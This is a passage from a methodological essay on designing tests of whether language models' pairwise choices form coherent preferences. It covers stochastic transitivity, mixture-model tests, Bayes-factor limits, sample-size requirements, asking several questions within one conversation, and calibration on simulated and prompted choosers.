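Chawla and colleagues think several latent orderings are more likely. Their argument relies on the sizes of the majorities, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure, so a model could have few cycles and high accuracy and still violate strong stochastic transitivity in the way they describe. Mazeika and colleagues themselves showed that a model can produce very different rankings when it plays different people. Llama 3.3 70B's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. However, the researchers had assigned these roles, as Gilg and colleagues had with the evil persona they tested.

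Zhou and Ackerman accept that a single ranking describes the choices well, but doubt that the ranking amounts to a set of desires. Wasson and colleagues found too little structure in many of their sets of moral choices to say that the model was ranking moral values at all.

Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of options. Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs of similar severity, in one presentation order at a time. Mazeika and colleagues compared outcomes that ranged from trivial gifts to global disasters, and averaged over both orders. A model that reliably prefers good outcomes to terrible ones, but has no stable preference among similar ones, would look coherent in Mazeika and colleagues' study and incoherent in Wasson and colleagues'.

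## How can a coherence test be designed so that pooling does not mislead it?

A researcher can keep pooling from misleading a coherence test in five steps: test each condition separately before combining them, choose a test that matches the claim, use statistics designed for inequalities, ask several questions in one conversation, and try the whole procedure on choosers with known preferences. Studies of language models have made a good start on the first three.

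### Test before pooling

The first step is to test every combination of wording, presentation order and item set separately, then test the pooled answers, and report both results. Wasson and colleagues did this for presentation orders and item sets. Token probabilities made this practical because they give a choice probability for each prompt without the model having to answer it repeatedly.

If every separate set fits a mixture, so does their average. A pooled failure of the mixture test therefore means that at least one separate set fails too. Averaging can also create a fit, so a pooled pass doesn't show whether the separate sets pass. With majority cycles, neither finding a cycle in the pooled data nor finding none shows whether the separate sets contain one. Chawla and colleagues use a sensible rule to interpret their results. If the excess violations disappear within fixed conditions,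 pooling probably caused them, and if they remain, wording and order are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Separate tests also need fewer assumptions about the items. A researcher can check whether choices among the seven stories in one of Wasson and colleagues' blocks fit a ranking without assuming that each story represents a particular moral principle.

Testing each condition separately leaves less data for each test. If 160 answers per pair come from eight conditions, each condition has only 20. Running many tests will also produce some failures by chance, about three in 60 at the 5% level. Token probabilities avoid both problems, but they aren't available for the final choice of a model that reasons before it answers.

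### Match the test to the claim

Papers often claim that a model's preferences are "coherent", which could mean several things. Each meaning needs its own test:

| Claim | Condition to test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The majorities follow one ranking | Weak stochastic transitivity | A majority cycle |
| Each option has one score, with the same noise in every choice | Strong stochastic transitivity | p(AC) below the larger of p(AB) and p(BC), when both are at least 1/2 |
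| Some mixture of consistent characters could give these answers | Membership of the linear ordering polytope | No set of weights that fits |
| The model is consistent within a conversation | No cycles among answers from the same conversation | Frequent cycles of this kind |

The right standard also depends on what the model is for. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of rankings may suit a model that serves many users with different moral commitments. In a high-stakes setting governed by a protocol, one firmly applied ranking may be better.

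Fitting a mixture is weak evidence of a single coherent chooser. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who speaks on the same issues as a firm Republican half the time and as a socialist the other half. A mixture of two rankings describes this politician perfectly, but most people would call them inconsistent. Of the 26 participants across Tversky's experiment and Regenwetter and colleagues' version of it, four made choices that fit a mixture but violated weak stochastic transitivity.

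Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a graded measure instead. They treat A as strictly preferred to B only if B's choice probability is less than a fraction λ of A's, and check whether these strict preferences are transitive for each value of λ up to 1. Choices count as less rational the wider the range of λ over which transitivity fails. With three equally weighted Condorcet characters, each pair splits 2/3 to 1/3, so transitivity fails whenever λ is above 1/2. In the weak cycle that two graded characters produced earlier, with majorities of 0.519, 0.519 and 0.515, transitivity fails only when λ is above about 0.93. The measure therefore distinguishes two cycles that a pass-or-fail test would treat alike.

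### Use statistics made for inequalities

The correction to Tversky's analysis showed that a test designed for exact probabilities can mislead when applied to a condition that only limits the probabilities. *Multibridge*, a paper about statistical software, makes the same point about theories that predict only an order.

If the observed proportions already satisfy the triangle inequalities, there is no violation to test. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with brain injuries, the researchers had 15 answers for each of ten pairs. They checked the inequalities first and used statistical software only for the sets that failed.

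A Bayes factor can measure support for a condition as well as evidence against it. The usual calculation starts by treating every combination of choice probabilities as equally likely and then updates on the answers. The Bayes factor, compared with an unrestricted model, is

(share of the updated probability that satisfies the condition) / (share that satisfied it at the start).

Song and colleagues treated values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a condition, values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive.

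This formula limits the evidence in favour. The top share can't exceed 1, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1 divided by the starting share. With three options, the limit is 1.33 for weak stochastic transitivity and 1.5 for the mixture model, so no number of answers could provide "substantial" support for either. The limits rise to about 2.7 and 4 with four options, and to about 8.5 and 20 with five. Substantial support by this method therefore requires at least five options for weak stochastic transitivity and at least four for the mixture model, but three are enough to refute either.

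People can differ greatly on such a test. A commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reanalysed data from Kalenscher and colleagues one participant at a time. Participant 1 had a Bayes factor of 19.4 for the mixture model, and Participant 8 had one of 8.53 for weak stochastic transitivity. For Participant 3, both models had Bayes factors below 0.001, and a mixture of lexicographic semiorders did much better. Averaging these participants would have hidden the differences.

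The free R package *multinomineq*, available on CRAN, calculates Bayes factors from either a list of inequalities or a list of the rankings in a mixture. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018) review the computational methods in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*.

When researchers pool presentation orders, a Bayes factor can appear to strongly support a mixture even if the model always picks the first option, as we saw with Song and colleagues' data. A newer test of weak stochastic transitivity avoids this problem.

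### A test that can confirm a ranking

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it may only mean that there are too few answers. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence that the majority choices form a ranking.

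For each set of three options, take the observed shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If the true majorities form a cycle in this direction, no true probability can be below 1/2, so any observed share below 1/2 is evidence against the cycle. With n answers per pair, each such share r adds

2n [ r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2 − 2r) ]

to a total. A second total uses the shares above 1/2, which are evidence against the reverse cycle. The smaller total is the score for those three options, and the lowest score among all sets of three is the test statistic. If it exceeds 4.23, the researcher can reject intransitivity at the 5% level. Toyoda proves that this critical value doesn't depend on the number of options, provided that there are enough answers per pair.

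Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each in 60 of 100 answers. The evidence against the first cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) is 4.03, and the evidence against its reverse is 8.05. The statistic is the smaller value, 4.03, which is just too low to confirm a ranking. About 105 answers per pair with the same 60–40 split would be enough. If a model always picked the option listed first, its statistic would be zero after averaging over orders, however many answers the researcher collected.

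Toyoda simulated the test with 3 to 15 options and 100 to 900 answers per pair. In the hardest intransitive case, the test wrongly confirmed transitivity about 5% of the time, which was the intended rate. When the choices contained a cycle with 60% majorities, this error never occurred in 2,000 trials. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues was generally better at confirming rankings with 55% majorities, but it assumes that no pair is close to evenly split. When some pairs were even, its error rate rose well above 5%. This is a serious drawback when testing language models, because their averaged choices are often close to even.

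The new test requires the same number of answers for every pair. Refusals can make the numbers unequal, and studies that compared only a fraction of the possible pairs, such as Mazeika et al., don't meet the requirement. A model that passes may still have more than one character, because a character with more weight than the others can determine every majority.

### Near-certain choices and the edge of the polytope

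A firm chooser can fail the mixture test because of a tiny irregularity, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. Given the first two probabilities, p(AC) must be at least 0.98 in a mixture, so even 0.97 would fail.

For a model that mostly follows the ranking ABC, the triangle inequality requires that the slip rate for A against C be no higher than the sum of the slip rates for the other two pairs. Here the rate is 3% for A against C and 1% for each of the other pairs, so the inequality fails. When a model is nearly certain about every pair, being slightly less certain about A against C can be enough to violate it.

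Reporting the distance from the polytope solves most of this problem. One version is the smallest change d such that altering each probability by no more than d would make some mixture fit. The linear program that checks for a mixture can find d as well. For three options, d is one third of the amount by which the triangle inequality fails:

| p(AB), p(BC), p(AC) | Mixture test | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
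| 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 | Fails | 0.003 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.51 | Fails | 0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Fails | 0.23 |
| 1, 1, 0 (a perfect cycle) | Fails | 0.33 |

Ok and Tserenjigmid object that this kind of distance is hard to compute when there are many options, and that it treats every mixture as fully rational. The second objection doesn't matter if the claim is only that some mixture fits.

A small distance may also come from how the probabilities were measured. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the two answer labels together had 98.4% of the probability on average for Llama 4 and 98.9% for Gemini, compared with 99.99% for the other three models. The researchers rescaled the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. That makes little difference to which option wins, but the probability discarded for Llama 4 and Gemini is larger than the 0.01 by which the first row of the table breaks the triangle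 inequality. None of the sets from these two models fit a mixture, while 13 of the 36 from the other three did. This may be a coincidence, but reporting distances would show whether the failures were large enough to matter.

### Small cycles need many answers

Detecting a weak cycle takes many answers per pair if researchers count answers instead of reading token probabilities. The standard error of a proportion near 1/2 is about 0.5/√n for n answers, so a majority of p is two standard errors above 1/2 when n is 1/(p − 0.5)². For a majority of 0.519, this is about 2,800 answers per pair. With that many, the observed majority would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so a reliable study needs roughly twice as many.

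| True majority | Answers per pair for two standard errors | Answers per pair for an 80% chance of reaching that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 36 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.519 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

These figures are for one pair, and a cycle needs three majorities. One of Chawla and colleagues' tasks has 1,225 pairs, so collecting 2,800 answers for each pair would take 3.4 million answers. A researcher who finds no cycles in a smaller study should therefore state how large a cycle had to be for the study to detect it.

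### Ask all three questions in one conversation

Pairwise probabilities can't show whether the same character gives successive answers. To find out, a researcher has to ask about all three pairs in one conversation and keep the answers together. Suppose this is done in 300 conversations, with the questions in random order. The table shows how many conversations of each kind to expect from five possible sources:

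| Source | ABC, BCA or CAB | ACB, BAC or CBA | Cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet characters, one per conversation | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condorcet characters, redrawn at each answer | 133 | 67 | 89 | 11 |
| One cyclic chooser that slips a third of the time | 133 | 67 | 89 | 11 |
| A cycle in a third of conversations, coin tosses in the rest | 75 | 75 | 125 | 25 |
| Redrawn characters that never contradict earlier answers | 222 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

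The first four sources give the same pairwise probabilities, 2/3 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, but their answers within a conversation are very different. Characters that last for a whole conversation never produce a cyclic set of answers, while characters redrawn for each question produce about 100 in 300 conversations, give or take 16. If a researcher found no cyclic sets in 300 conversations, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

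The second and third rows are identical, and no pairwise data can distinguish them, a point Birnbaum also makes in his critique of mixture models. In both cases, each answer follows the cycle with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so repeating the questions wouldn't help. Telling them apart would require another kind of evidence, such as differences in the model's written reasoning.

In other cases, joint data can reveal cyclic preferences that the triangle inequality misses. Birnbaum gives an imaginary example with 200 blocks of three answers. The person chooses A over B in 79.5% of blocks, B over C in 60.0% and A over C in 40.5%, which a mixture of rankings could produce. If the answers were independent, about 55 blocks would contain the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The actual count is 71, and a chi-square test clearly rejects independence (26.7, against a critical value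 of 13.3 at the 1% level). His true-and-error model fits the data almost perfectly if the person holds the cyclic preference in 66% of blocks and the ranking ACB in the rest, while the best version without cyclic preferences fits badly.

A researcher could instead ask for a full ranking in one answer, which takes fewer queries when there are many options. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so this format makes every chooser look consistent. The rankings are useful when compared with separate pairwise choices. Suppose a model gives the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. If these come from a mix of characters who each hold one of the rankings, the pairwise choices would show 2/3 majorities. A single chooser with firmly cyclic preferences might give the same three rankings by breaking its cycle at a random point, but its pairwise choices would be nearly unanimous.

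### When the model can see its earlier answers

Asking several questions in one conversation could hide a cycle, because the model sees its earlier answers and may make later ones agree with them. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the model draws a new character for each answer but never contradicts itself. It produces no cycles, just like a model that keeps one character for the whole conversation.

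Two checks can distinguish lasting Condorcet characters from redrawn characters that avoid contradictions. The first is to count the rankings that appear, since the lasting characters produce only three of the six and the redrawn ones produce all six. The second is to compare answers by the question's position in the conversation. With the lasting characters, the model picks C over A two-thirds of the time at every position. With the redrawn ones, it does so 67% of the time when the question comes first and only 41% when it comes last. If the researcher shuffles the questions, each pair comes first in about 100 of the 300 conversations and last in another 100, which is enough to detect a gap of this size.

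Models don't automatically agree with their earlier answers. In Song and colleagues' 2026 study, showing models a record of their recent choices made the majorities less consistent. But that record covered many pairs, and the effect may differ when three related questions follow one another.

A lasting character is hard to tell apart from the influence of earlier answers, because in an ordinary chat model only the text carries over from one answer to the next. If the prompt is always the same and each answer is a single token, a character can last only because the earlier answers lead the model to continue in the same way. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* examines the general problem by comparing models in which individuals differ in a fixed, hidden way with "twin" models in which earlier observations reinforce later ones. If the difference is fixed,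 every past observation is equally informative about the next, and a reinforcement model needs special assumptions to imitate this. So if a language model's latest answer influenced its next one much more than its first answer did, copying would be a better explanation than a lasting character.

Researchers can also hide the earlier answers by copying a conversation and continuing each copy differently. For example, the model could first write a few sentences about what matters in this kind of choice. The researcher would then ask about A and B in one copy, B and C in another, and C and A in a third. All three copies would contain the same opening text, but none would contain an answer to another question. Psychologists use unrelated questions to hide earlier answers, but these are less useful with a language model because the earlier answers are still in its input.

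If the opening text selects a character, the three answers should fit a ranking more often than answers from unrelated conversations do. Writing the text could also make the model more consistent than it would otherwise be, so the results describe the model only after it has stated its priorities.

### Calibrate on simulated choosers and prompted characters

The last step is to run the whole procedure on simulated choosers with known preferences, to learn what its scores mean before applying it to a language model. For example, Buchanan and Foster score transitivity only when the first two choices imply a ranking, such as A over B and B over C. Coin tosses score 50% on this measure and 75% on the usual one, which counts every set of three answers. Condorcet characters redrawn at each answer score 40% and 67%, respectively. A reported transitivity of 70% would therefore be above chance on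 Buchanan and Foster's measure but below chance on the usual one.

A good set of simulated choosers would include one that follows a single ranking with slips, one that mixes several characters, one with a true cycle, and one that follows only position or the letters used as labels. The simulation should match the real study's number of answers, pooling and refusal rate. Chawla and colleagues did part of this when they tested how well their method recovered known characters. But all their simulated choosers mixed graded characters with coin tosses, so the results don't show how many characters the method would report for a cyclic chooser.

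Prompted characters are a harder and more realistic check because the model still has its habits, such as favouring options in a certain position. A researcher could use May's marriage partners and prompt the model to judge them by intelligence, looks or wealth, which should give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. After confirming that each prompt produces its ranking, the researcher would draw the prompts at random with the weights used earlier, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The pooled answers should then show the same majorities of 65%, 80% and 55%.

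An analyst who doesn't know about the prompts should find a majority cycle and a good fit to a mixture. If each prompt lasts for a whole conversation, almost no answer sets should be cyclic. If the researcher draws a new prompt for every answer, about 95 of 300 sets should be cyclic. A fourth prompt could produce a real cycle by telling the model to choose whichever of two Efron dice is more likely to win.

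Some of the data for such a check already exist. Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of simulated politicians, and Gilg and colleagues measured those of an "evil" persona, in both cases one character at a time. Pooling such answers in known proportions would show whether a method can recover the characters behind them, but it would not show that an unprompted model contains any characters.

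Joint data, meaning several answers from the same conversation, are scarcer. Song and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues, and Wasson and colleagues all based their conclusions about mixtures on questions they asked separately. Their data therefore can't show whether a character lasts from one answer to the next, but a few hundred conversations about one well-chosen cycle could.
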